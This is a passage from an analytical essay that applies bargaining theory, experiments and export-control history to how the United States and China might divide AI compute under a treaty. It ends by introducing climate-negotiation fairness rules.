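The race is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the leader and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to the follower. An agreement is worth 0.9 in total, which is 0.3 more than the race. Each side gets half of that gain, so the leader ends up with 0.63 and the follower with 0.27, a 70:30 split.

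Either side would accept less than its Nash share rather than race. The leader does better than racing with anything above 0.48/0.9, or 53%. The follower needs at least 0.12/0.9, or 13%, so the leader can't get more than 87%. An equal ceiling gives the leader 50%, slightly too little, and a freeze at 90:10 gives the follower 10%, also too little. The two most conspicuous formulas therefore fail, even though an agreement would make both countries much safer.

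If the risk of catastrophe in a race is 80%, the fallbacks shrink to 0.16 and 0.04. The Nash split becomes 57:43, and the leader's acceptable share ranges from 18% to 96%. Either an equal ceiling or a freeze would leave both countries better off than racing.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Fallbacks (leader, follower) | Nash split | Leader's acceptable share | Equal ceiling | Freeze at 90:10 |
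|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64, 0.16 | 77:23 | 71% to 82% | leader refuses | follower refuses |
| 40% | 0.48, 0.12 | 70:30 | 53% to 87% | leader refuses | follower refuses |
| 50% | 0.40, 0.10 | 67:33 | 44% to 89% | both accept | follower refuses |
| 60% | 0.32, 0.08 | 63:37 | 36% to 91% | both accept | both accept |
| 80% | 0.16, 0.04 | 57:43 | 18% to 96% | both accept | both accept |

The Nash split moves towards half as the risk of catastrophe rises, because a catastrophe would be equally bad for both countries. The leader's advantage is only worth something if the race ends safely, so the more likely a catastrophe is, the less the leader gives up by not racing.

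The leader accepts parity once the risk reaches about 44%, but the follower doesn't accept the freeze until it reaches 55%. With these numbers, an equal ceiling can therefore succeed where a freeze can't if the risk is between about 44% and 55%. The leader accepts less equal ratios at much lower risks. A ratio of 5 to 3 gives it 62.5%, which beats racing once the risk passes 30%, and a ratio of 3 to 1 is enough at 16%. A ratio of 4 to 1, which matches the odds of winning, is acceptable to both countries at any risk above the 10% that would remain under an agreement.

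The last result explains why the freeze does so badly here. The freeze offers the follower 10% of the influence, but the follower has a 20% chance of winning a safe race. If the leader's chance of winning were 90%, the same as its share of compute, both sides would accept a freeze even if it improved safety only slightly. So whether a freeze is a realistic offer depends on whether compute predicts who would win, and the short lead of American models is some reason to doubt that it does.

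The width of the acceptable range matters as much as the Nash split. The range spans 11 percentage points when the race carries a 20% risk, 33 points at 40% and 78 points at 80%. In a very dangerous race, almost any division is better than none for both governments, so they can settle on whichever number stands out. Parity would give the leader seven points less than its Nash share of 57%, but the leader might not think the difference worth another year of talks. In a milder race, the round numbers fall outside the range because one government would do better by racing than by accepting them. If both governments believe that racing is no more dangerous than an agreement, and they share the same estimate of each side's chances of winning, no formula can leave both better off than racing.

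Bargainers have a reason to move towards the Nash split even when the range is wide. The economist Frederik Zeuthen argued in 1930 that each side compares what it would gain if the other gave way with what it would lose if the talks failed. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show how this reasoning leads to Nash's product. Suppose that the race carries a 40% risk, the leader demands 85%, and the follower offers it 65%. Each would gain 0.18 if the other gave in. But by accepting the other's offer, the leader would get 0.105 more than a race is worth to it, and the follower only 0.015 more. The follower therefore has little to lose by holding out, and the leader is under more pressure to concede. The pressure on the two sides is equal only when the leader's demand is as far above the Nash split of 70% as the follower's offer is below it.

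### Walking out and talking on

In Nash's formula, any improvement in the leader's fallback raises the leader's share, even if the fallback is far worse than what the leader was going to get anyway. Some negotiations don't work this way. An employee on £30 an hour gains nothing by mentioning another job at £15, because the employer knows the employee would never take it.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, worked out which fallback belongs in Nash's formula by modelling two bargainers who take turns proposing a division. In one version, both are impatient, so they lose something with every refusal. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse for good. When the loss or risk from a single refusal becomes tiny, both versions lead to a Nash solution, but with different fallbacks.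 The fallback is what the bargainers get while they are still negotiating in the first version, and what they would get after a collapse in the second.

An option to walk out, which economists call an outside option, works differently. Suppose two equally patient bargainers would divide 0.9 equally, taking 0.45 each, if neither could leave. If the leader can leave for a race worth 0.48 to it, the follower has to raise its offer to 0.48 to keep the leader from leaving, but has no reason to offer more. The leader gets 53% of the total instead of the 70% that Nash's formula gave it. If the race is so dangerous that it is worth only 0.16 to the leader, the leader would not leave, so the follower can ignore the threat and they divide equally. Under this rule, shares are equal whenever the risk in the race is above 44%, the same point at which the leader becomes willing to accept parity.

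The choice between 70% and 53% depends on what happens while the governments talk. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that in wage talks during a strike, the right fallback is what the employer and the workers each get while the strike lasts. In AI talks, the companies on both sides would presumably go on building, so the countries would be racing even while they negotiated. This favours Nash's formula and 70%.

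The 53% would apply if both countries had stopped all frontier development and neither got any benefit from AI until they agreed. A temporary freeze is more plausible. During the talks, the leader would keep its 90% share at the lower risk, so it would have no reason to hurry. The follower would have a reason to leave, since a race is worth 0.12 to it and a continued freeze only 0.09. The leader would therefore have to offer just enough to keep the follower in the talks, which gives a split of 87:13. With the same two countries and the same odds, the leader's predicted share is 53%, 70% or 87%, depending on what both sides are allowed to do during the negotiations.

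Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that when two sides agree in order to avoid delay, the more patient side gets a larger share. If one side discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 10%, the more patient side gets two-thirds of the total.

The outside option rule depends on the assumption that a bargainer who wants to leave must first hear the other side's offer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant by Avner Shaked in which bargainers can leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer, as in a quick deal over the telephone. They can then present an offer as final, and the theory no longer settles whether the other side should believe them. Ponsati and Sakovics (1998), in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, found that if both sides can leave after a refusal and get nothing, a range of divisions is possible, some after long delays. Either government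 could walk out of AI talks at almost any moment, so the theory may not predict a single division, and focal points would then regain some of their influence.

### Two other ways to divide the gain

Nash's conditions can be disputed, especially the one about irrelevant alternatives. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a different set of conditions that also leads to a single solution, in which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained. Two years later, Kalai proposed a third solution, which gives both sides equal gains over their fallbacks.

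In the race model, equal gains, gains in proportion to each side's maximum possible gain, and Nash's product all give the same split. When the risk in a race is 40%, an agreement adds 0.3 in total, and whatever one side gives up the other receives in full, so each side could gain at most 0.3. All three rules therefore give each side a gain of 0.15, which results in a 70:30 split.

The bargaining solutions no longer all agree when the two sides' best possible gains are unequal. Suppose the American Senate would never ratify a treaty that left the United States with less than 65% of the compute. The Nash solution stays at 70:30, because the Senate has ruled out only treaties that were not going to be chosen anyway, and the equal-gains solution doesn't move either. But the follower's best possible gain has fallen from 0.3 to 0.195, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives the leader about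 74%. American negotiators often cite the Senate as a reason they can't concede more. If such a constraint strengthens their position even when the likely deal already satisfies it, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution describes the negotiation better than the Nash solution does.

The solutions also give different results when the two sides value influence differently. Equalizing gains then requires comparing a unit of satisfaction in Washington with one in Beijing, a comparison Nash's method was designed to avoid.

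### Unequal fallbacks in the laboratory

In experiments, people often don't make full use of a strong fallback, although all these theories assume that they do. *When Norms are Abandoned* (Pham, Jiang and Kamijo, 2025) reports that people who had not earned their positions were strongly drawn to an equal split in several experiments, including a test of Nash's conditions in *Two-person bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974).

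Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, have since measured how strong this pull is. They had 176 people in Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. The players earned their fallbacks by turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence a string. One player in each pair had shorter strings, which made a large gap between their fallbacks likely. In some pairs, both players then made a single demand at the same time, and got only their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than £10. Other pairs had two minutes to exchange proposals freely.

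Here, Nash's solution predicts that each extra pound of fallback will raise a player's final payoff by 50 pence and lower the other player's by 50 pence. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player's fallback was worth more than £5, so an equal split would have cost that player money. The results changed sharply once a fallback exceeded £5.

| Among pairs that agreed | Neither fallback above half | One fallback above half |
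|---|---|---|
| Equal splits, simultaneous demands | 54% | 5% |
| Equal splits, free bargaining | 42% | 8% |
| Response to fallbacks as a share of Nash's prediction, simultaneous demands | 25% | 72% |
| Response to fallbacks as a share of Nash's prediction, free bargaining | 68% | 87% |

When an equal split left both players at least as well off as walking away, about half of the agreements were exactly equal. When it left one player worse off than walking away, equal splits almost disappeared, and in free bargaining the agreements were so close to Nash's prediction that the difference could have been due to chance.

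Governments can talk for as long as they like, so free bargaining is the closer parallel. In the race model, the leader's fallback is worth more than half of an agreement when the risk in the race is below 44%. If governments behaved like the players in Aberdeen, equal ceilings would be rare below 44%, and the leader would get most of what Nash's formula gives it. Above 44%, equal ceilings would be common, and the other deals would be less unequal than the formula implies. At an 80% risk, if the response to the fallback were 68% as strong as the formula predicts, the leader's average share would be between 54% and 55% instead of 57%.

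In a similar experiment in 2013, the same two economists assigned the fallbacks at random, between 5% and 45% of the total. Players responded to their fallbacks about 40% as strongly as Nash predicted with simultaneous demands, and about 60% as strongly with free bargaining. Those figures are close to the ones for earned fallbacks below half, which suggests that earning a strong position may matter less than one would expect. A later experiment by Feltovich found that people make more use of a fallback they have earned, though the difference was small. American negotiators would surely say that their country had earned its lead, though Chinese negotiators might attribute part of it to export controls.

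Face-to-face talks seem to strengthen the pull of equality. In experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer from 1982, which Anbarci and Feltovich discuss, one player could have taken around 80% of the total without a deal. A substantial number of pairs still split the money equally, which left the favoured player worse off than with no deal. The players sat across from each other and both had to sign a record of the deal. A national delegation seems unlikely to give up a lead because it is embarrassed to ask for more in person.

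*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two predictions for bargainers who could leave for an alternative. The usual prediction puts the alternative into Nash's formula as the fallback. The outside option rule treats the alternative as irrelevant unless a bargainer would really take it, and this prediction did better. The players in Aberdeen, by contrast, responded to fallbacks that were too small to be worth taking. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, however, because the Aberdeen players would get their fallbacks when time ran out, which made the fallbacks more like the result of a deadlock than an exit.

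In all of these experiments, the experimenters decided which formulas to look for. Pham and colleagues asked the participants themselves. Their 114 students first chose a rule for dividing money:

- equal division, where each gets half of the total
- equal gain, where each gets back what they put in plus half of the profit, which in this game is the Nash solution
- proportional division, where each gets a share in proportion to what they put in

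Participants then earned endowments by moving sliders on a screen, formed pairs, and put their endowments into a common pot that grew. If a pair couldn't agree on how to divide the pot, each person got back only their endowment. With endowments of 400 and 100 yen and a pot of 2,000, equal division gives 1,000 each, equal gain gives 1,150 and 850, and proportional division gives 1,600 and 400.

The students chose equal gain most often (40%), followed by proportional division (35%) and equal division (25%). They chose before they knew whether they would be the larger or the smaller contributor, and many changed their minds when they found out. Even if two partners had chosen the same rule, either could reopen the question. The larger contributor asked to do so in all 20 pairs that reopened an equal division, and the smaller contributor asked in 42 of the 43 pairs that reopened a proportional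 one. When pairs went on to bargain freely, 52% of their agreements were closest to equal gain, whichever rule they had started from.

An equal ceiling on AI compute corresponds to equal division, and a freeze is a form of proportional division. The experiment suggests that a leader would argue against the ceiling and a follower against the freeze, even if both had praised the principle beforehand. It also suggests that they have a fair chance of settling on a ratio that splits the gain equally. But the students could easily calculate equal gain because they knew both endowments. Two governments would first have to agree on how dangerous the race is and who would win it, so equal gain may be much harder to find in practice than either simpler rule.

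### Loosening the assumptions

The model treats the race as all or nothing. If the loser kept some influence, say 20% to the winner's 80%, the leader would expect less from racing. With a 40% risk of catastrophe, the fallbacks would be 0.41 and 0.19, the Nash split would be 62:38, and the acceptable range for the leader's share would be 45% to 79%. The leader would therefore accept parity at a level of risk where it refuses in the all-or-nothing case. How decisive a lead in AI would be is one of the most disputed questions in the field, and a government that expects a decisive victory will hold out for more than one that expects a long rivalry.

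The model also values half of the influence at exactly half as much as all of it, but governments may well care more about avoiding total defeat than about winning outright. Suppose that for both of them utility rises with the square root of influence, so that half the influence is worth 71% as much as all of it. In the race with a 40% risk, the leader's acceptable share then runs from 28% to 98%. An equal ceiling and a freeze both become acceptable, although the Nash split hardly changes, at 68:32. Caution on both sides thus widens the range, as danger does. If only the follower is cautious, its share shrinks and the Nash split becomes 81:19. This fits a general result described by Rasmusen, that the more risk-averse bargainer gets the smaller share.

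The assumption that the two governments agree about the odds is more doubtful. If they disagree only about the danger, a deal is still possible whenever both think an agreement is safer than a race, but the terms would favour the less worried side. If the leader thinks a race carries a 20% risk and the follower thinks 60%, the leader insists on at least 71% and the follower would concede up to 91%. Both would accept even the freeze at 90:10. This gives each government a reason to sound calmer about AI than it is, which makes public statements a poor guide to what officials believe.

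Disagreement about who would win is more serious. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites several studies finding that people who go to court often do so because both sides expect to win. In the race model, suppose that the leader puts its own chance of winning a safe race at 80% and the follower puts its own at 50%. These estimates add up to more than 100%, so at least one side is too optimistic. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the leader wants at least 71% of the compute and the follower at least 44%, so no agreement is possible. A higher risk lowers both demands. At 40%, the leader needs 53% and the follower 33%, so they can agree despite the excess optimism.

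The assumption that influence is proportional to compute matters most for the freeze. China's models are only months behind with about a ninth of the compute, so influence may grow much more slowly than compute. If it grew with the square root of compute, a 9 to 1 compute advantage would give the leader only three times as much influence, or 75% of the total. The follower would accept the remaining 25% if the race carried a 40% risk. The Nash split of 70:30 in influence would then correspond to a compute ratio of about 5.4 to 1. An equal ceiling would still fail, since equal compute means equal influence on either assumption. But if small compute advantages compound, for instance because AI systems speed up research on their successors, influence might grow with the square of compute. A compute ratio of only about 1.5 to 1 would then give the leader its 70%.

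Nash's 1950 paper dealt with the simpler case in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent. Two countries racing to build a dangerous technology can affect each other without consent. In 1953 Nash proposed a theory, summarised by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, in which each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. Those commitments set the fallbacks, and the bargaining then proceeds as in the 1950 paper.

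The theory implies that a more dangerous AI race gets the follower a better deal, because it lowers both sides' fallbacks but lowers the leader's by more. When the risk of catastrophe rises from 40% to 80%, the follower's Nash share rises from 30% to 43%. The follower could therefore gain in negotiations by threatening to race recklessly, while the leader would do better if everyone believed the race would be safe. Such a threat works only if the follower is bound to carry it out, because once talks had failed, recklessness could no longer win it a better deal and would endanger its own country as much as its rival.

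## How pressure and time change the racing fallback

In the race model, the 70:30 split depended on a race being worth 0.48 to the leader and 0.12 to the follower. A government can change those values and get better terms by strengthening its own fallback, for example by building data centres faster, or by weakening the other side's, for example by withholding chips.

If an agreement is worth T in total, and value can pass freely between the two sides, Nash's rule gives the leader

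(T + d1 − d2) / 2

For a given T, the terms depend only on the difference between the two fallbacks. Lowering the follower's fallback by 0.1 helps the leader as much as raising the leader's own by 0.1. A measure that lowers both fallbacks therefore improves the leader's terms if it lowers the follower's more.

Pressure on the follower makes unequal formulas easier to agree on and equal ones harder. Suppose tighter chip controls raise the leader's chance of winning a safe race from 80% to 90%, while the risk of catastrophe in a race stays at 40%. The leader's fallback becomes 0.54 and the follower's 0.06, and the Nash split moves to 77:23. The follower would now accept as little as 7%, so it would sign the 90:10 freeze it refused before. If the leader instead sold enough chips to reduce its chance to 70%, the split would be 63:37, and the leader would accept an equal ceiling.

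### Whether China would accept second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling (holding China back) to get a mutual deal.

An earlier essay, Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), suggests that whoever comes second in the race could face annihilation in a war against a country with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. A very unequal treaty might leave the follower almost as exposed. If influence grew with the square of compute, a freeze at 9 to 1 would give the follower only about 1% of the influence, less than the 7% it would insist on even after the tighter controls in the example above. On that assumption,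 no realistic pressure would make a freeze acceptable to China, and a threat could only help get it to sign a more equal treaty.

The 2025 essay proposed such an arrangement. The two countries would jointly run the world's best AI laboratory and get roughly equal shares of inference compute, which runs finished models. Goldstein and Salib thought limits modelled on nuclear disarmament would fail because a country that gives up AI also loses its medical and economic benefits, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on something useful.

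They also warned that a country falling behind in the race has a strong incentive to attack the leader before the lead becomes permanent. The race model leaves this option out. If throttling worked too well, the follower might choose war over racing or signing, which would make the leader's fallback much worse.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, draw the opposite conclusion about what China wants. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that China strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, gaining ground by speeding up while everyone else slows down. They want the United States to act alone, without a treaty, to deny China chips and other inputs.

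A weak fallback would give China a reason to negotiate, but it should also make China settle for less, which would suit an American government that wanted a treaty. The case against signing therefore depends on the claim that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg support that claim mostly by analogy, citing China's record on trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. These analogies don't establish China's intentions, though Dodge and Hochberg may be right about them.

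In public, Chinese officials have asked for cooperation and shared technology, as Premier Li Qiang did in July 2025 when proposing the World AI Cooperation Organization. Before the September summit, Beijing reportedly demanded rules that would be equally effective against American companies. A private remark recalled by a columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) was blunter. The columnist had told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took years after the Cuban missile crisis to start cooperating on nuclear weapons, and the counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". A single anonymous, secondhand remark is weak evidence of policy, but it fits the claim that China fears being locked into an inferior position.

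### Chip exports as a lever

The United States influences China's fallback most directly through chips. But to win concessions with them, it has to make sales or restrictions depend on what China does. If it sells chips unconditionally, it strengthens China's fallback and gets no concessions in return.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and other American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return, and had already won a trade truce in October without offering chips.

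The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists Nvidia's H200, one of its most powerful chips, among the products covered. The Federal Register text (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.

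The United States had thus set a fixed 2-to-1 ratio on its own, though only for new shipments of certain chips. At the cap, China would get one in three of the H200s going to the two countries, a much larger share than the tenth of existing compute it holds.

Few of the chips arrived, partly because Beijing was rationing them. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quoted Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, telling Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports". When the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, China was approving imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing gave up compute in the short run, but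 Chinese firms that never come to depend on American chips would be hurt less by losing access to them.

By December, American policy had become stricter, though not consistently. Kessler had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. On November 16, however, the Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict Chinese firms' access to American chips through data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had said in May that exporters needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world, but those firms could still rent chips in other companies' data centres abroad. The new rule requires licences for chips going to data centres that serve these firms, and it adds licence requirements for five more countries, as Johnson (2026)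 reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

The announcement came days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, but accounts of that meeting mention no Chinese concession on AI limits in return. The restrictions also still have gaps. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, and notes that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Rhodium Group treats withdrawing the H200 licences as a possible future policy, so they were apparently still in force in early December.

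Its scenarios for the gap between American and Chinese compute also suggest how long the lever will last.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supervised rental | 7:1 | 5:1 | 3:1 |
| Strict controls | 12:1 | 17:1 | 5:1 |

Strict controls widen the gap sharply in 2027 in either case. But if Chinese factories do well, the gap in 2030 is smaller than today's 6 to 1 even under strict controls. An American government that doubted that its controls would hold might therefore want to settle around 2027, while a Chinese government confident in its factories would want to wait.

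### How parity shortens the leader's warning time

A leader considering a pause wants to know how soon a cheating follower could overtake it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a, and ideas spreading from the leader close a fraction δ of the remaining gap, G, each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

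ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

The spread of ideas slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the spread of ideas, so it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower that is also six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and advances entirely through its own research, would take only 4.4 months.

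The model is then used to test whether the two sides can sustain a pause when either might secretly resume work. Each side gets a payoff of 2.5 if both respect the pause, 1.0 in an open race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other side doesn't respond in time. If the other side finds out in time, both return to the race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. Reaching that chance in 4.4 months instead of 12 takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

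Neither side will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's baseline cost, that is enough only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. Compute doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause, so the time available shrinks.

| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Months to catch a leader that halts at the start | Last month in which the pause can hold |
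|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 | never |
| 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 | never |

If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could begin even at equal compute, but it would fail within a year because by then the follower would need only 2.4 months to catch up.

A leader therefore has a reason to refuse an equal ceiling even if it would be content with half the influence. Under a ceiling of 50, its warning time would shrink as the follower built up from 10 units. The leader might sign only if inspections were much better than a freeze would require, or if the follower's limit rose in stages. A low ceiling would be less of a problem for warning time. Catch-up time depends on the follower's own research speed, which a ceiling of 10 would not increase because it allows the follower no new chips. However, the leader would have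 far fewer chips to respond with. Any binding cap on total compute would also stop the growth that shortens the warning time in Gan's model, where the two sides pause research but keep adding chips.

Chip controls have two opposite effects. If they cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter, its catch-up time lengthens from 12 months to 13.5. But if the leader uses its advantage to claim a larger share of control, the follower has less to lose by cheating. When the leader's share rises from 50% to 55%, both in a race and under the agreement, the longest the pause can hold falls from 18.9 months to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9 months.

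Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the payoffs are invented. If the model uses the scenario's own risk of catastrophe, which is much higher, the pause can hold only from about month 6 to month 10. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, although in the main example a leader that waited out all 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first. The exact months deserve little weight, but the model gives a clear reason why a follower with more compute of its own leaves the leader less time to react.

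### Building up before the count

Formulas based on existing strength reward a side for building more before the count. Under a freeze, each extra unit in place on the counting date raises that side's limit by one unit for as long as the agreement lasts. It raises the limit by half a unit if both sides must halve what they have, and by 1.1 units if both may grow by 10%. It doesn't raise the limit under an equal ceiling or a 5:3 ratio with a stated level.

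Suppose both governments expect a freeze in a year. If the follower doubles its compute from 10 units to 20 while the leader stays at 90, the ratio drops from 9:1 to 4.5:1. The leader can restore the old ratio by doubling too, but then both will have paid for many data centres and sped up the AI progress they meant to slow.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, analyse a similar incentive. Two equal countries each divide their resources between weapons and production. They then share what is left peacefully, but more weapons would improve a country's chances in a war and therefore its position in the talks. The model compares three rules:

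- Splitting the surplus gives each country its war payoff plus half of the gain from peace.
- The Nash solution, which amounted to splitting the surplus in the race model, differs from it here because dividing the resource also affects the gains from trade.
- Equal sacrifice makes each country fall equally far short of the best deal it could have hoped for.

The more a rule depends on the war payoffs, the more both countries arm. With moderate gains from trade (an elasticity of substitution of 3 between the two countries' goods), the model's equations imply that each country spends about 41% of its resources on weapons when they split the surplus, 37% under the Nash solution and 31% under equal sacrifice. If they expected to fight, each would spend 50%. In every case the two arsenals cancel out and each country gets half of what remains, so the spending on weapons is wasted. With larger gains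 from trade, neither country arms under equal sacrifice.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos don't discuss freezes or ceilings, but their reasoning suggests that a freeze would encourage building even more directly, because it would permanently entitle each side to whatever strength it had when the freeze began. An equal ceiling removes that reward, but some incentive to build remains, since extra compute still improves a side's prospects if the talks fail. Naval powers between the wars, including Japan, faced a similar temptation to build.

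Negotiators could avoid rewarding new construction by counting compute as of a past date, but they would then have to agree on what each side had on that date. To count smuggled chips towards its baseline, China would have to admit that it had them.

### Why longer deals are harder to agree

Governments can also change their terms by waiting. Political scientists had generally argued that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) accepts this but points out that a long future also gives states more reason to bargain hard over the terms of an agreement.

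In the model, two states must choose between two deals, each of which favours one of them. Both lose something every year without a deal, and each decides how long to hold out. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]) years

Here x and y are what one state would get each year from its better and its worse deal, c1 and c2 are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. The yearly benefits of cooperation total 1. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10%, so the expected delay is one year. If the states care more about the future and discount it at 5%, the delay doubles. If both costs double, the delay halves, so fear of an AI catastrophe should shorten the talks.

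The same logic applies to deals with a fixed term. A government that must accept a 5 to 3 ratio indefinitely has more reason to hold out than one that must accept it for two years. Fearon notes that states often reach short-term agreements quickly, such as joint interventions in currency markets, while territorial disputes like Russia and Japan's over the Kuril Islands can last for decades. These are broad comparisons, not a test of the theory. The result is also less certain when the two sides can propose compromises, as they could with compute ratios, because some bargaining models then predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays.

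The early Cold War offers a closer parallel. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Fearon reads this as a decision to endure a costly arms race, expecting that the other side would have to give way first. The American and Chinese governments could reason the same way about AI, with the US trusting in export controls and China in domestic factories. Both could then refuse to settle, even though they can't both be right about whose position will improve.

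Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them. A weaker state accepts worse terms only because it would suffer more without a deal. If China signed an unequal treaty and its chip production then improved, it would have less reason to comply.

A short, renewable agreement would lower the stakes and might expire before a follower could exploit the shrinking warning time in Gan's model. But if each renewal reset the limits to current strength, both sides would have a reason to build up their strength before each renewal.

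### Exit clauses and a mutual veto

An agreement of any length needs rules for leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that they mainly specify how a single state may withdraw, not when the whole treaty should lapse. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

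The value of leaving an agreement depends on how the agreement has changed the two sides' relative strength. The race resumes at 9 to 1 after a freeze, but at parity after an equal ceiling that the follower has had time to reach. If each side then had an even chance of winning, a race with a 40% risk of catastrophe would be worth 0.30 to each, down from 0.48 for the leader and up from 0.12 for the follower. The same exit clause would therefore be worth much more to the follower under an equal ceiling than under a freeze.

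For this reason, a leader that has to cut would rather store its surplus chips than destroy them, while the follower would want them destroyed. Stored chips would let the leader recover much of its advantage within the notice period.

A mutual veto would go further by removing the race as a fallback. Finke describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt development by withholding its key. The hardware might resemble the design in Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which adds a separate processor to each AI chip to make verifiable claims about how the chip behaves. Rival blocs could each supply one of two such processors, and the device would lock if their outputs didn't match. Aarne and Petrie warn against letting one bloc design the only processor that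 governs the other's chips, because it could include a deliberate flaw and use it to restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

If each side had a working veto, a breakdown in talks would lead to a shared halt. If that halt were equally bad for both sides, their fallbacks would be equal and Nash's rule would divide the benefits evenly, however many chips each side owned. The leader would be like the player with three aces, which were worth nothing without the fourth. If the halt also shut down everyday AI services, the country that relied on them more, which could well be the United States, would be under greater pressure to concede. A leader therefore has reason to resist a mutual veto even if it accepts the limits themselves. Even with a veto in place, a side with secret chips outside the system could still race.

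Finke's recommendations assume that no such system exists. Without one, a country that broke the agreement would mainly lose its reputation, which matters most if it still hopes to trade with the other parties.

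## Fairness rules in climate negotiations

Governments that want a larger share usually argue that it is fair, and rarely that they could manage without a deal. A cap on greenhouse gas emissions poses much the same problem as a cap on compute, and climate negotiators have argued about what a fair share is since the early 1990s. The United States and China have been on opposite sides for most of that time.

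### The rival rules

Some fairness rules divide the emissions a treaty would still allow, and others divide the cost of the reductions. *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) defines several of these rules exactly.

*Grandfathering* gives countries emission allowances in proportion to their past or present emissions, so a country that produces 20% of the world's emissions gets 20% of the allowances. Its defenders point out that people built their power stations and factories when this was allowed, and that limits close to present levels disrupt their lives least. Critics say the rule rewards the countries that did most to cause the problem.

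*Equal percentage cuts* have the same effect, because they leave every country's share of emissions unchanged, and Lange and colleagues treat the two as a single rule. But "everyone cuts by 30%" sounds like equal effort, while "those who emit most may go on emitting most" would be hard to defend in a speech.

*Equal emissions per person* gives a country with 5% of the world's people 5% of the allowances. Supporters argue that nobody owns the atmosphere, so an American has no better claim to it than an Indian. The rule does not adjust for cold winters or long distances, and a strict version would require rich countries to buy huge numbers of allowances from poor ones.

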